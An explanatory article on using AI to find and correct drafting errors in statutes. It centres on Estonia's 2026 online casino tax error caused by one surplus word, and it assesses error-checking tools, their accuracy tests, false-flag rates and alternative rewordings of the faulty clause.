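# AI correction of errors in statutes, with and without a lawyer's review

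## Drafting errors, the lawyers who correct them, and degrees of automation

AI correction of statutes is the use of artificial intelligence to find drafting errors in laws and write replacement wording. A drafting error is wording in a bill or statute that does not express what the legislature meant, such as a reference to the wrong section or a missing term. Lawyers have long found and corrected these errors by hand, and many parliaments and governments employ lawyers called legislative counsel to write and check bills. AI systems can now do part of this work, so governments have to decide how much of it to leave to lawyers. In semi-autonomous correction, the AI proposes new wording and a lawyer accepts or rejects each change. In fully autonomous correction, the AI makes changes without a lawyer reviewing each one.

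### The Estonian gambling tax error

In January 2026 Estonians learned that their parliament, the Riigikogu, had accidentally stopped taxing online casinos because of one surplus word. Estonia's gambling tax law, the *Hasartmängumaksu seadus*, lists what the state taxes in one section and sets the rates in another. Item 5 of the list covers operators' combined takings from remote games of chance and remote games of skill, minus the winnings they pay out. Roulette and most other casino games are games of chance. In December 2025 parliament cut the rate on item 5, but the clause for 2026 set the rate at 5.5% of the "skill game" sum in item 5. Games of chance were still on the list but had no rate.

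The amending act, the Riigikogu's *Hasartmänguseaduse ja teiste seaduste muutmise seadus* (2025), sets the rates for 2027, 2028 and 2029 in its § 2, at 5%, 4.5% and 4%. The 2026 rate is in § 3, by itself, for a technical reason: a law of 2023 had already scheduled a different rate for that year, and parliament had to overwrite the earlier amendment before it took effect. Percentages aside, the four clauses on item 5 are identical, except that the one in § 3 has the extra word *osavusmängu*, "skill game". Anybody who laid the four side by side would have seen it. (The later cuts may never arrive. As Evans (2026), in *Estonia halts gambling tax cuts as Finland prepares to open market*, reported in November, Estonia has proposed to hold the rate at 5.5% from July 2027.)

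How the word got in is disputed. Tanel Tein, the member of parliament who led the bill, blamed Finance Ministry officials. According to his account in ERR News' *Finance minister, Eesti 200 MP blame officials for online casino tax mixup*, a ministry comment in September 2025 needlessly added "skill games", a correction in November removed the term, and it reappeared in the text for the second reading, which parliament then passed.

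Parliament's papers support the beginning and the end of that story. The bill that sixteen members laid before the Riigikogu on 23 September already contains the word in § 3. The finance committee's list of changes for the second reading, the Riigikogu's *Muudatusettepanekute loetelu* (2025), has 32 numbered proposals, none of which changes § 3. So if somebody deleted the word in November, the deletion was probably made in a working draft and never became a formal amendment. Staff who then prepared the second-reading text from the original bill and the listed amendments would have restored the word without anyone deciding to.

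Many people had the chance to notice the error. Ministry officials commented on the draft, and sixteen members signed it. The finance committee reviewed it closely enough to propose 32 changes, and parliamentary staff handled the text throughout. The full chamber passed the bill on 3 December, the president promulgated it on 18 December, and the State Gazette published it on 30 December, two days before it took effect. In *From Slip-Up to Solution*, modparl counts the president's office as a layer of scrutiny too. Even after all these steps, the Estonian Tax and Customs Board's *Gambling tax* page listed the 2026 rate for remote "games of skill" at 5.5%, in line with the faulty clause.

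Jürgen Ligi, the finance minister, who had opposed the bill, told ERR News that it had skipped the usual approval rounds, which made such mistakes more likely. The committee submitted its list on 17 November, two days before the scheduled second reading. In three of the 32 proposals it dropped a provision, saying that the bill's urgency left no time to analyse it.

Somebody may have noticed the error before the vote. Aivar Kokk, a finance committee member from the Isamaa party, first alerted the press. SoloAzar's *Estonia Faces Revenue Loss After Tax Law Error Leaves Online Casinos Untaxed* (2026) reports him as saying that the issue had already come up in committee. If Kokk and Tein are both right, people found the error but failed to get the correction into the text that members voted on. Better error detection would not by itself have prevented that.

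Press figures for the cost differ by a factor of about twelve, mostly because they cover different periods. ERR News' *Casinos voluntarily pay €500,000 in donations after tax error* reports that the state budget assumed €27 million from remote gambling tax in 2026. That is a little over €2 million a month, the monthly figure modparl gives. The faulty clause was in force for January and February, since the repair took effect on 1 March and was not retroactive. Two months' loss comes to about €4 million, which matches the ministry's estimate and the figure in SBC News' *Estonia adopts rapid-fire changes to fix iGaming tax loophole* (2026). A July 2026 WIRED headline gave $28 million. This fits €2 million a month for a whole year, or €24 million, at about $1.17 to the euro. It would then be the loss if nobody had repaired the law all year.

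Even €4 million overstates the final loss, because the casinos voluntarily paid some of the tax. ERR News' *Estonia's online gambling tax cut fails to lure new operators* reported that operators paid about €815,000 for January and €1.12 million for February, which leaves roughly half of the €4 million unpaid. A supplementary budget transfer covered a €220,000 shortfall at the Cultural Endowment of Estonia, which receives part of the tax. The €4 million is itself an estimate of tax that nobody assessed, and Ligi had said all along that his ministry expected the lower rate to bring in less.

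### Types of drafting error

The gambling bill is a useful source of examples of smaller faults because the finance committee gave a reason for nearly every change it proposed. The faults range from trivial to expensive, and the size of an error in the text does not reliably indicate its effect.

Numbering mistakes are the simplest drafting errors. In the bill's first version, the sections jump from § 4 to § 7, which is harmless. But § 2 also has two points numbered 4, one setting the 4% tax rate and the other dividing surplus revenue between culture, sport and the state budget. The commencement clause delays "point 4" until 2029, so a literal reading could have held back the money for culture and sport by three years. The committee fixed this by renumbering before the vote.

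Stale cross-references are probably the most familiar drafting error. They appear when someone repeals or moves a provision but leaves a reference to it elsewhere. When the committee chose to repeal paragraph 2 of § 17 of the Gambling Act but keep paragraphs 3 and 4, it had to strike "2" from a reference in paragraph 4. Repealing a paragraph on lotteries also required it to correct references in two other sections. A change can also leave a whole rule without a purpose. When the committee dropped a scheme for suspending gambling permits, it had to delete a line in the tax law about returns during a suspension.

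A wrong connective can exclude people from a benefit. One bill offered grants to non-profit bodies working in the fields of culture *and* sport. Read strictly, this required a body to work in both fields, so a choir that did no work in sport would not have qualified. The committee replaced "and" with "or", explaining that a body need work in only one of the two fields.

Omissions are harder to see because nothing on the page draws attention to them. A clause on regional cultural funding listed folk culture, sport and physical culture, but left out the arts. The committee added them and described the change as removing an obvious inaccuracy. The inaccuracy was obvious to people who knew the Cultural Endowment's statutory purposes, which are in a different provision.

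In some contradictions, a reader cannot tell which side is the mistake. The committee added a requirement that the Finance Ministry study the law's effects by 1 February 2029, but the explanation underneath gives the deadline as one year after the law takes effect, "1 February 2027". The act passed with the 2029 date. Perhaps the committee changed its mind and forgot to update the explanation, or perhaps somebody mistyped the year in the law. An AI system could report the mismatch in seconds, but it could not determine from the two texts alone which date parliament wanted.

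The skill-game clause is one of the errors that change who pays, and people disagree about how to describe it. In modparl's account, the law lacked a word and was meant to raise the tax, whereas the act has a word too many and lowered it. The confusion is understandable because, for casinos, the missing term is "games of chance", and either adding it or deleting "skill game" would restore the tax. The intent was about as clear as it ever gets, since in SBC News' *Estonia inadvertently abolishes online casino tax* (2026) a gambling operator's lawyer calls the exemption a clerical error that everyone understood as such.

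A correction can be substantive even when the intent behind it is clear. Lawyers distinguish an editorial change, which an official may make to published law without a vote because it leaves the legal effect unaltered, from a substantive change, which alters anyone's rights, duties or liabilities. In the memorandum to the correcting bill, the Riigikogu's *Seletuskiri hasartmängumaksu seaduse muutmise seaduse eelnõu juurde* (2026), Tein describes the deletion of the word as a technical clarification but concedes that the faulty text left games of chance as if without a tax rate. Restoring the rate meant that casinos owed money they had not owed the month before, so this small edit was substantive by any ordinary test.

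In other cases the parties dispute whether there is an error at all. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law* (2025) describes how a single typo in a 900-page law nearly brought down the Affordable Care Act, the American health care reform, in 2015, before the Supreme Court excused it. The law tied insurance subsidies to marketplaces "established by the State", but many states had left theirs to the federal government. Supporters of the law called this loose drafting, while the people who sued argued that Congress had meant what it wrote.

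### Who drafts, checks, enacts and publishes a statute

Who drafts laws varies by country. In New Zealand, a single office, the Parliamentary Counsel Office, drafts them. Tech Policy Press' *Governments Are Using AI to Draft Legislation* reports that the office has tried AI for first drafts of explanatory notes, which accompany a bill and are not law. Elsewhere, ministry lawyers write most government bills and circulate them to other ministries for comment. Members of parliament can usually introduce their own bills, which may not be circulated in this way.

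The Estonian gambling bill was a members' bill, and its explanatory memorandum, the Riigikogu's *Hasartmänguseaduse, hasartmängumaksu seaduse, hasartmängumaksu seaduse muutmise seaduse*, names the members who signed the bill as its authors. But the Finance Ministry formulated one of the committee's 32 proposals, according to a note on that proposal. With several people involved in the drafting, it is hard to say who was responsible for precision. The commentator Külli Taro argued in ERR News' *Expert* that members are responsible for lawmaking but need not be able to draft in legally precise terms, and that correctness is the responsibility of the parliament's chancellery, its permanent staff. The chancellery had by then dismissed a veteran adviser over the wording.

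Lawyers and legislators check a bill at several stages. Counsel or ministry lawyers read the draft before it is introduced. Between readings, a committee considers the bill, hears from officials and interested groups, and proposes amendments, each of which can fix one clause but introduce an error in another. In Estonia, the chamber debates the amended text at second reading and votes at the end. This bill needed a majority of all members, including those absent. The president then promulgates the act, which must be published in the State Gazette before it becomes binding.

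An amending act is mostly a list of instructions to replace a number in one place or insert words in another. Hardly anyone but a lawyer can read it, so editors apply the instructions to the older law and publish a consolidated text, which is the statute with all later amendments included. The English version of the Riigikogu's *Gambling Tax Act* (2009) is a consolidated text. It is marked as in force from 1 March 2026 until 31 December 2026, because the next tax rate is due to start the following day.

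Members vote on the amending instructions rather than the consolidated text that taxpayers read. The clause in § 3 looks harmless by itself, and a reader has to compare it with item 5 of another section to see that item 5 also covers games of chance. After the news broke, Luukas Ilves, the Estonian government's former chief information officer, gave the existing law and the amendment to two AI models, Claude and Gemini, and asked about inconsistencies. By his account to modparl, both found the problem immediately. Within days he had built a public tool that checks every bill. His test of the two models is weak evidence of how often they would catch an unknown error, because newspapers had already reported this one, but it does show that the missing step was comparing the two texts and not settling a fine point of law.

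### Degrees of automation

AI can automate this work to different degrees, and much loose talk about "AI fixing the law" comes from failing to distinguish them.

At the low end of automation, the AI only flags passages, meaning it reports that they may contain an error. People decide whether each flag is right and write any repair themselves. A flag on a sound passage is called a false flag. Ilves's experiment used AI in this way. Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, seems to have had the same use in mind when encouraging parliament to consider AI tools "to avoid possible errors", in remarks that Tech Policy Press quotes.

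At the next level of automation, semi-autonomous correction, the AI also writes the new wording, and a lawyer accepts or rejects each change. For the Estonian bill, the AI would have proposed "delete *osavusmängu* from § 3", perhaps citing the three error-free clauses in § 2 as its reason, and a lawyer at the ministry or the chancellery would have decided whether to accept it.

At the next degree of automation, the AI makes the changes and a lawyer supervises them in bulk. The lawyer might read a sample, such as one change in twenty, or receive notice of every change and have a week to veto it. These arrangements count as fully autonomous correction because most changes take effect without a lawyer having considered them individually. Even a lawyer with a veto may let the period run out without reading the changes. At the highest degree of automation, no lawyer is involved.

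In 2020 Lance Eliot, a writer on AI and law, proposed a finer scale of seven levels of autonomy for AI legal reasoning, from no automation to superhuman performance. He modelled it on the levels that the car industry uses for self-driving vehicles. The scale is of historical interest here because it grades what a system can do, whereas the degrees above concern who decides on a change, and a government may well limit a very capable system to flagging errors.

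The degree of automation has to be considered together with whether the AI corrects a bill before the vote or a law already enacted.

| What the AI does | To a bill before the vote | To a law already enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Flags a passage | Counsel or members write an amendment; the legislature votes | Someone drafts a correcting bill, or an official makes an editorial change |
| Proposes wording, and a lawyer decides each change | Approved changes enter the bill; the legislature votes on the result | Approved changes go into a correcting bill, or into the consolidated text if they are editorial |
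| Makes changes, and a lawyer checks a sample or may veto | The legislature votes on some wording that no lawyer has considered | Unless a bill follows, some changes reach the published law without a lawyer's decision or a vote |
| Makes changes with no lawyer | The legislature votes on changes that only the AI has checked | Unless a bill follows, the published law changes with neither a lawyer nor a vote |

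A legislature can still vote on a text that an AI system has corrected without a lawyer's review. Suppose an AI system had deleted the surplus word from § 3 on 1 December 2025 and no lawyer had checked the change. Parliament would still have voted on the correct text two days later, and the tax would have rested on that vote like any other tax. If the same system had instead deleted the same word from the consolidated text on 2 January 2026, after the vote, casinos would have appeared to owe millions because of an edit that no elected person had approved. They would have had an excellent case for refusing to pay.

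A lawyer's involvement and a parliamentary vote can also be separated after enactment. Estonia's parliament, the Riigikogu, corrected the law with an ordinary act, *Hasartmängumaksu seaduse muutmise seadus* (2026), whose operative part is one sentence deleting one word. An AI system could draft such a bill without a lawyer's help, and members could still debate it and vote it down. Conversely, a government could keep a lawyer involved in every change but skip the vote, as already happens whenever an official makes an editorial change by hand.

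The vote is a doubtful safeguard against drafting errors. Members vote on whether casinos should pay 5.5% or 6%, and few compare § 3 with § 2. The vote on 3 December 2025 gave the faulty clause the force of law without exposing the error. If an AI system had made fifty small changes to the bill that week, the vote would have made those law too, whether or not anyone in the chamber knew about them.

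## How AI finds drafting errors and how often it is right

Legislators rarely notice drafting errors in the bills they vote on, so someone has to find the errors before the vote or in the published law. Software can help in four main ways: applying fixed rules about references and terms, using a language model to compare a bill with existing law, translating the text into formal logic, and searching a whole legal code. Each method needs different material and misses some kinds of error.

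### Checking references, numbers and defined terms

The simplest method needs no AI in the modern sense. A programmer writes rules that any well-formed statute should satisfy, and a program reports each breach. The program checks for cross-references to provisions that don't exist, terms used without a definition, and gaps or repeats in the numbering of sections and points. On the Estonian gambling bill, such a program would have reported the numbering mistakes and, if it also had the text of the Gambling Act, the outdated cross-references that the committee had to correct.

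Checks like these are cheap to run, give the same result every time, and suit the conventions in official drafting manuals. According to Tech Policy Press, Italy's Chamber of Deputies has backed GENAI4LEX-B, a project that checks bills against drafting standards and summarises committee amendments.

However, rules about form cannot catch an error that is well formed. The surplus word in the gambling bill would have passed every check above, because item 5 exists, "skill game" is a proper term of Estonian gambling law, and the numbering is correct. A reference to the wrong section also passes if that section exists, as does "and" where the drafter meant "or".

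Another mechanical check is for mistakes that editors make when they work amendments into the consolidated text. A program applies the amending acts to the older law in order and flags any difference between the result and the text that the state has published. LawVM's *Riigi Teataja correction* describes a case from Estonia, where replaying the amendments to the law on auditing exposed an omission in the consolidated text. The publisher reviewed the report, confirmed the omission and corrected it. According to LawVM, not every difference is the publisher's error, presumably because the program can also misapply an instruction. Replay would not have caught the gambling error, because Parliament enacted the surplus word and a correct replay would have reproduced it.

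### Comparing a bill with the law it amends

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini, can work on ordinary prose without anyone first writing rules for it. A user supplies the bill, the law it amends and an instruction, or prompt, asking for inconsistencies. The model returns a list of suspected problems with reasons. In principle, it can find errors even in well-formed text, such as a grant clause that leaves out the arts, by comparing what a provision covers with what the rest of the law suggests it should cover. But the results depend on the wording of the prompt and on which texts the user included, and a short list does not prove that the rest of the bill is sound.

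Luukas Ilves made this sort of comparison in his experiment with the gambling tax. After Claude and Gemini had both reported the problem, he decided to build a tool to check every bill. He is neither a programmer nor a lawyer, so he used Lovable, a service that writes software from plain-language descriptions. He told modparl that he had a working prototype within minutes and spent three or four hours refining it. Most of the trouble was in fetching the full texts, because the parliament's data service kept timing out. He put the tool online the next morning under the name Apsakaleidja, roughly "slip-up finder".

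Apsakaleidja collects each draft bill that the Riigikogu publishes as open data and has a language model check it for inconsistencies, missing references, ambiguous wording and unintended legal consequences. It presents the results through three "lenses": logic, impact and systematic coherence. The model also gives each finding a risk rating, using a very simple prompt that asks it to judge severity. Ilves admitted that some of the "high risk" findings are "very pedantic" and that no human judgment goes into the ratings yet, so anyone who wants only the serious errors has to read the whole list.

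The bigger weakness is that Apsakaleidja reads only the bill, whereas the two chatbots in Ilves's original test also had the existing law. Apsakaleidja might still have caught the gambling error, because the extra word stands out beside the three error-free clauses in the same act. But without the existing law, which shows that item 5 also covers games of chance, the word looks like untidy drafting and could easily have ended up among the pedantic findings. Adding the existing law is difficult because, as Ilves pointed out, draft bills do not map one-to-one onto existing laws. Somebody has to work out which laws each bill affects, and in which version.

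Some coverage overstates the tool's record. Tech Policy Press credits Ilves's tool with flagging the casino loophole, but he started building it only after reading about the loophole in the news.

Ilves's original test was much easier than checking a new bill because the error was already public. He knew that the amendment contained a mistake and that the older law would reveal it, so he chose the right two documents. A parliamentary official has many bills to check, most of them probably sound in the relevant respects, and does not know which older laws to give the models. Ilves could also recognise the right answer, while the official would have seen it as just one item on a list. A single test of a faulty text does not show how often the same models would wrongly report inconsistencies in a sound one.

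A test on a single error is also weak evidence, because a method that catches only one error in five will still pass it one time in five. To be 95% confident that a method catches at least 90% of errors, a tester would need to see it catch all of about 29 different errors. A method that catches fewer than 90% would do that less than 5% of the time, since 0.9^29 is just under 0.05. Trying two models on the same error adds little, because an error that is easy for one is probably easy for the other.

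Officials later told Ilves that they had used Apsakaleidja to find and correct new errors in bills they were working on. This is somewhat better evidence than the original test, because nobody had publicised those errors beforehand. But the report is second-hand and includes no figures for how many flags the officials read and dismissed.

It is uncertain how far the Estonian state has adopted such checks. In February 2026 the prime minister was still only encouraging parliament to consider them. By July, the summary line of a WIRED article, reproduced in AInauten's *The $28 Million Mistake That Inspired Estonia's AI 'Fuckup Finder'*, described Estonia as "using AI to spot legal errors before they become law". The line doesn't identify an institution or a system. It could equally refer to an official tool inside the Riigikogu or to a few officials trying bills in Apsakaleidja. AInauten comments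 that accuracy in real use still looks unproven.

In March, Lehtmets (2026) reported in *Estonia Is Making AI Feasibility Assessment Mandatory in Its Legislative Process* that the Estonian government had proposed changing its rules on legislative drafting from 1 May 2026. Officials preparing a new law would have to assess whether automation or AI could help carry out the policy. The proposal would not require anyone to use AI to check the bill's wording.

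### Translating provisions into formal logic

In formal-logic checking, someone translates the provisions into rules that a computer can execute, and a logic program then searches for situations in which the rules give no answer or two different ones. For the gambling tax, one rule would tax operators on remote games of chance and remote games of skill, and another would set the 2026 rate for remote games of skill at 5.5%. A search for taxed games without a rate would then return remote games of chance. The result follows strictly from the rules and is the same on every run, neither of which is guaranteed with a chatbot.

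Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz found that most of the difficulty is in the translation when they tried the method on section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code (*LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency*, 2025). This section exempts gains from the sale of a home, up to $250,000 for one person and $500,000 for a married couple, if the sellers have owned and lived in the home for two of the previous five years. People who sell earlier because of a new job or a similar reason still get an exemption, but the statute proportionately reduces the dollar limit, "whichever is applicable". The tax scholar Sarah Lawsky had pointed out that the statute doesn't settle which limit applies when only one spouse meets the two-year test.

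Take a husband who has owned and lived in the house for years and a wife who has lived there for 12 months. If each spouse's limit is worked out separately, the couple can exempt

$250,000 + $250,000 × 12/24 = $375,000.

If the joint limit of $500,000 applies, it must be reduced in proportion to a joint period, which the statute does not define. The limit would be $250,000 using the wife's 12 months and $500,000 using the husband's full 24. Averaging the two periods to 18 months gives $375,000 again, and Yadamsuren and colleagues report that the two readings consistently agreed under averaging. They must agree, because reducing $500,000 by the average of the two fractions gives the same total as reducing each $250,000 half by its own fraction.

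To build the checker, the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, translate the section into Prolog, a programming language in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer derives what follows. They ran the code and fed the error messages back to GPT-4o until the code ran without errors. Then they had a newer model, GPT-5, compare the code with a formal model that Lawsky had written, which exposed four legal mistakes. First, the code contained only one of the two readings, so it could not have found a conflict between them. Second, it reduced the exemption according to the time a seller had lived in the home, although the statute uses the shortest of three periods. Third, it reduced the exemption for people who had a good reason to move but had also met the two-year test. Fourth, it let one spouse's history count for both.

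None of these mistakes stopped the program from running. Because a translation can run and still misstate the law, someone who knows the law, or has a trusted model of it, needs to compare the two. Expert guidance appears to help. Yadamsuren and colleagues report that an earlier experiment by Kant and colleagues reached 100% accuracy on a simplified insurance contract when experts guided the translation.

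The corrected program varied only the time since one spouse had last used the exemption, from 1 month to 36, which would be tedious to do by hand. At 1 month, the separate limits gave $260,417 and the joint limit gave $20,833. The gap narrowed with each month, and from 24 months onwards both gave $500,000. A legislative counsel deciding whether the flaw is worth a correcting bill would want to know who is affected and by how much.

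Yadamsuren and colleagues describe the program as capable of identifying inconsistencies autonomously, which is true only in the narrow sense that it generated new sets of facts on which the two readings differ. The researchers had supplied both readings, which they could do because Lawsky had already found the ambiguity. A logic program cannot discover that an English phrase can have two meanings if the translation contains only one of them. The researchers list the discovery of unknown inconsistencies as future work, which seems appropriate.

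Translation can also remove an error before the program runs. A language model translating the Estonian clause might render "skill game sum in item 5" as "the sum in item 5", because that makes better sense, and the logic program would then detect no error. Formal checking also misses errors that create no contradiction, such as a drafter typing 55% instead of 5.5%.

Some of the conflicts AI finds have no practical effect. For example, US tax regulations have since settled the section 121 question by adding the spouses' separate limits together. A program that reads only the statute would still report the conflict, and in a sense it would be right, but couples no longer need Congress to fix it.

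### Searching a whole code

Old law poses a different problem, since nobody has picked out a bill or section to check. The US Code alone has roughly 33 million words, according to *Code Rot* (Ho, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026), which describes past attempts to search it by hand. In the 1970s Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a professor, had a team of law students look for provisions that discriminated by sex. They worked for months and acknowledged in their report that the list was incomplete. In the 1980s the Justice Department tried to count all federal crimes and gave up after two years.

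An exhaustive AI search checks every provision in a code against a question, such as which provisions require an official to write a report, and lists candidates for lawyers to read. The usual shortcut, retrieval, fetches only the passages that look most relevant, so it can miss a provision with unusual wording. STARA, a statutory research tool from Stanford, searches exhaustively, and San Francisco's City Attorney has used it to find reporting requirements to repeal.

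Ho and colleagues are concerned with "code rot", meaning provisions that have become outdated, obsolete or unenforceable, so most of what STARA found there was probably not drafting error in the strict sense. For example, a requirement to send an annual report to an office that closed decades ago may have been exactly what the legislature intended at the time. The same kind of search could find drafting errors if a lawyer can phrase the error as a question, such as which provisions refer to a repealed statute, but it will miss errors nobody thought to ask about.

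AI will also miss contradictions between provisions that each look fine alone, unless someone has it compare them. A code of 10,000 provisions has almost 50 million possible pairs. Cross-references and shared terms can narrow these down, but two provisions may conflict without mentioning each other.

The San Francisco ordinance, which removed about a third of the city's reporting requirements, is good evidence that lawyers found STARA's lists useful but poor evidence that the lists were accurate. The number of repeals depends partly on which reports the city wanted to keep, and it doesn't show how many requirements the search missed or listed wrongly. One way to measure what a search misses is to compare its results with a complete list from another source, but the Ginsburg and Justice Department projects suggest that such a list is hard to get. An easier way is to have lawyers read a random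 sample of the provisions the tool passed over.

Ho and colleagues argue that general-purpose AI is poorly equipped for statutory text and that a purpose-built tool, STARA, does better. They cite a trial at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, where staff used AI to look for regulations that went beyond the underlying statute. An employee said that in a couple of places the AI had misread a correct regulation and wrongly flagged it. The example shows a weakness, but without a count of the passages the AI got right, it cannot show how a general model compares with STARA.

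### What the accuracy tests measured

Yadamsuren and colleagues also used three prompts to test whether GPT-4o could find the section 121 flaw without a logic program. In the first, they attached the section and asked for any inconsistencies. GPT-4o went through many provisions but missed the flaw. In the second, they hinted that two rules both apply in some situation and sometimes give different outcomes, but GPT-4o picked the wrong pair. In the third, they quoted the phrase "whichever is applicable", said it seemed inconsistent and asked for an explanation. GPT-4o then explained the flaw correctly and cited all the relevant provisions.

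The reported success rate of 33% represents one success in three prompts, all about the same flaw in one section. The main experiment used each prompt once, after pilot runs had given stable answers. GPT-4o succeeded only when the prompt already contained the answer. It failed on the first prompt, which matches the situation of someone checking a bill for unknown errors.

Attaching the Prolog rules to the prompts did not raise the success rate. With the third prompt, the rules made the explanation worse, because GPT-4o no longer mentioned the provision on the spouses' separate limits. With the first prompt, GPT-4o proposed four inconsistencies, including one in how the reduced exemption fits with the formula for couples, which is quite close to the real flaw. The single evaluator scored this as a failure, but a more lenient lawyer might have given some credit, so even the score of zero depends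 a little on the evaluator.

A larger test measures a more basic skill, whether models read statutes correctly. About half a dozen lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend roughly six months compiling a 200-page comparison of the states' unemployment insurance laws. In *AI for Statutory Simplification*, Hariri and Ho (2025) built LaborBench from the tables in this comparison. It is a set of 3,700 questions with known answers. One question, asked about each state, is whether people can choose to have state income tax withheld from their benefits. Five models answered the questions using a search system that fetched passages from the state codes.

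The best result was an F1 score of 0.67. F1 combines precision, the share of a system's positive answers that are right, with recall, the share of the true cases that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A system has to do well on both to score highly. The search system accounted for 0.18 of the score. When Hariri and Ho had models cite their sources, the top five citations included 93% of the correct provisions, which suggests that more of the remaining trouble lay in reading the provisions than in finding them.

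In one of the mistakes, Gemini gave the threshold for being an employer as 20 days under Colorado's law and 20 weeks under the federal law it is modeled on. Both laws count somebody as an employer who has employed a person on 20 days, each in a different calendar week. The federal answer has some basis, because the Labor Department's table uses "20 Weeks" as shorthand for the rule. But a tool that looked for drafting errors by comparing the two answers would wrongly report that the laws differ.

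GPT-4o and the five models in LaborBench all date from 2024, so these scores do not describe the models of 2026. Several of the five, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were small, cheap versions even then. A current model might well find the section 121 flaw with the first prompt, but repeating that test would prove less than it did in 2025, because Lawsky's analysis and the later experiment are public and a newer model may have learned the answer from them. A fair test of current models needs errors that nobody has written about, mixed with plenty of sound provisions so that the tester can also count false flags.

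### Why false flags can outnumber real errors

Even an accurate tool can produce mostly false flags when errors are rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a code has 10,000 provisions, 50 of which contain a drafting error, and that a tool finds 90% of the errors and wrongly flags 2% of the sound provisions. The tool would find 45 errors, miss 5, and wrongly flag 199 of the 9,950 sound provisions. Only 45 of its 244 flags, or 18%, would be right.

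The proportion depends heavily on how common errors are and how cautious the tool is. Each of these invented cases also has 10,000 provisions:

| Case | Provisions with errors | Errors found | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 50 | 45 | 199 | 18% |
| A more cautious tool that finds 60% of errors and flags 0.1% of sound provisions | 50 | 30 | 10 | 75% |
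| The original tool on a much worse text | 500 | 450 | 190 | 70% |

Some new drafts may resemble the last case. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* relays a Politico report that members' offices in the US House of Representatives are sending bills written with ChatGPT and Claude to legislative counsel. The bills are reportedly full of wrong terms and incorrect citations, and the lawyers spend longer repairing them than they would have spent writing the bills themselves. A checker's flags would more often be right on drafts like these, and simple rule checks would catch many of the bad citations. A code that lawyers have maintained for decades is probably closer to the first case.

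When a lawyer decides on each change, the 199 false flags take up the lawyer's time. At 15 minutes each, reviewing all 244 flags takes 61 hours, while reading all 10,000 provisions at the same pace would take 2,500 hours. The tool is therefore still worth using, as long as the lawyer stays attentive through a list on which about four flags in five are wrong.

Without a lawyer, the same tool would rewrite 199 sound provisions to repair 45 faulty ones. Many of the unnecessary rewrites might be harmless, such as a synonym or a clearer word order. But if more than 45 of the 199 (about 23%) change the meaning, the code will contain more errors than before, even if all 45 repairs are correct. Counting errors is a crude measure, since one lost tax can matter more than a hundred outdated references. The 45 repairs might restore such a tax, or one of the 199 rewrites might remove one.

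A second automatic check could remove many of the false flags. If it rejected nine in ten of them and one in ten of the true flags, about 20 false flags and 40 real errors would remain. This arithmetic assumes that the second check makes different mistakes from the first. Two language models may well misread the same phrase, in which case the second would approve many of the first one's false flags. Rule checks and logic programs fail in other ways, so they are better for checking a language model's output, but they can judge only the changes that somebody has expressed as rules.

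Checking a sample afterwards would reveal the false flags much sooner than the missed errors. A lawyer who read 20 of the 244 changes would almost certainly find several unnecessary ones. But the 5 missed errors are among the 9,756 provisions that the tool left alone, and a lawyer who read 200 of those provisions at random would have about a 90% chance of finding none of the errors.

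## How a correction is worded

After a tool finds a real error, someone still has to write the new wording and decide when it takes effect. Many drafting errors have several plausible repairs. The Estonian gambling clause contained only one surplus word, but there were at least five ways to reword it, and two of them would have created new errors.

### Possible repairs of the Estonian clause

The faulty clause set a 5.5% rate on the "skill game" sum in item 5, but item 5 covers both remote games of chance and remote games of skill. The table compares five rewordings.

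| New wording | What it would tax at 5.5% | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The *game of chance* sum in item 5 | Remote games of chance | Remote games of skill lose their rate |
| The *game of chance and skill game* sum in item 5 | Both | Repeats a list that item 5 already contains |
| The *remote gambling* sum in item 5 | Both | The added words do nothing |
| The sum received from *remote gambling* | Both, plus online betting, lotteries and tournaments | Taxes some operators twice |
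| The sum in item 5 | Both | None apparent |

Adding "games of chance" to the rate clause is probably the first repair that comes to mind. Aivar Kokk, the member of parliament who alerted the press, said in SoloAzar's report that games of chance "were left out" of the year's taxation. With this repair, if parliament later added another kind of game to item 5, it would also have to add that game to the rate clause, or the game would go untaxed as the casinos did.

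Some drafters favour spelling things out. Manfred Kohler, who has contributed to dozens of EU laws, argues in *The Loophole* (2025), the journal of the Commonwealth Association of Legislative Counsel, that laws should be complete and detailed, and he welcomes "every additional meaningful sentence" that settles a question of interpretation. But naming both kinds of game in the rate clause would not settle any question of interpretation, because item 5 already names them.

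"Remote gambling" is a riskier choice because the Gambling Act defines it broadly, as any gambling in which the operator takes bets and pays out winnings through an electronic device. This is harmless while the clause refers to item 5, but without that reference the clause would also cover online betting, which has its own 5.5% rate elsewhere in the list. Read literally, the law would then charge online bookmakers 11%. Online lotteries, which already pay 22% of their ticket sales, would also owe a second tax. The act that introduced the error, which the Riigikogu passed in December 2025, also narrowed the definition of remote gambling, excluding games in land-based venues and on certain passenger ships. A drafter or an AI system working from the earlier definition would therefore have misjudged what the term covered.

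Parliament chose to delete "skill game", which avoids these problems. Without those words, the clause has the same form as the clauses for 2027, 2028 and 2029, and it automatically follows any later change to item 5.

### The start date and the actual repair

The later the correction took effect, the more tax the state would lose, at roughly €2 million a month. Tanel Tein, who had led the original bill, introduced the correcting bill on 14 January 2026 and proposed that it take effect the day after publication. Estonian law generally requires at least six months between the adoption of a tax change and its start. In the Riigikogu's memorandum to the bill, Tein argued for an exception on the grounds that the error was technical and recent, and that neither the casinos nor the tax authority had made extensive changes because of it.

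The finance committee then moved the start to 1 March. According to createIT, a software company with gambling clients, the committee did this because the tax runs by calendar month and a start on the first of a month suited existing IT systems. A mid-February start would have required operators to split that month's takings in two.

The State Gazette published the correcting act on 18 February, so waiting until 1 March added ten untaxed days, worth about €700,000. The usual six months' notice, counted from the vote on 10 February, would have run until 10 August. If the tax had then started on the first of the next month, casinos would have gone untaxed for eight months, at a cost of about €16 million.

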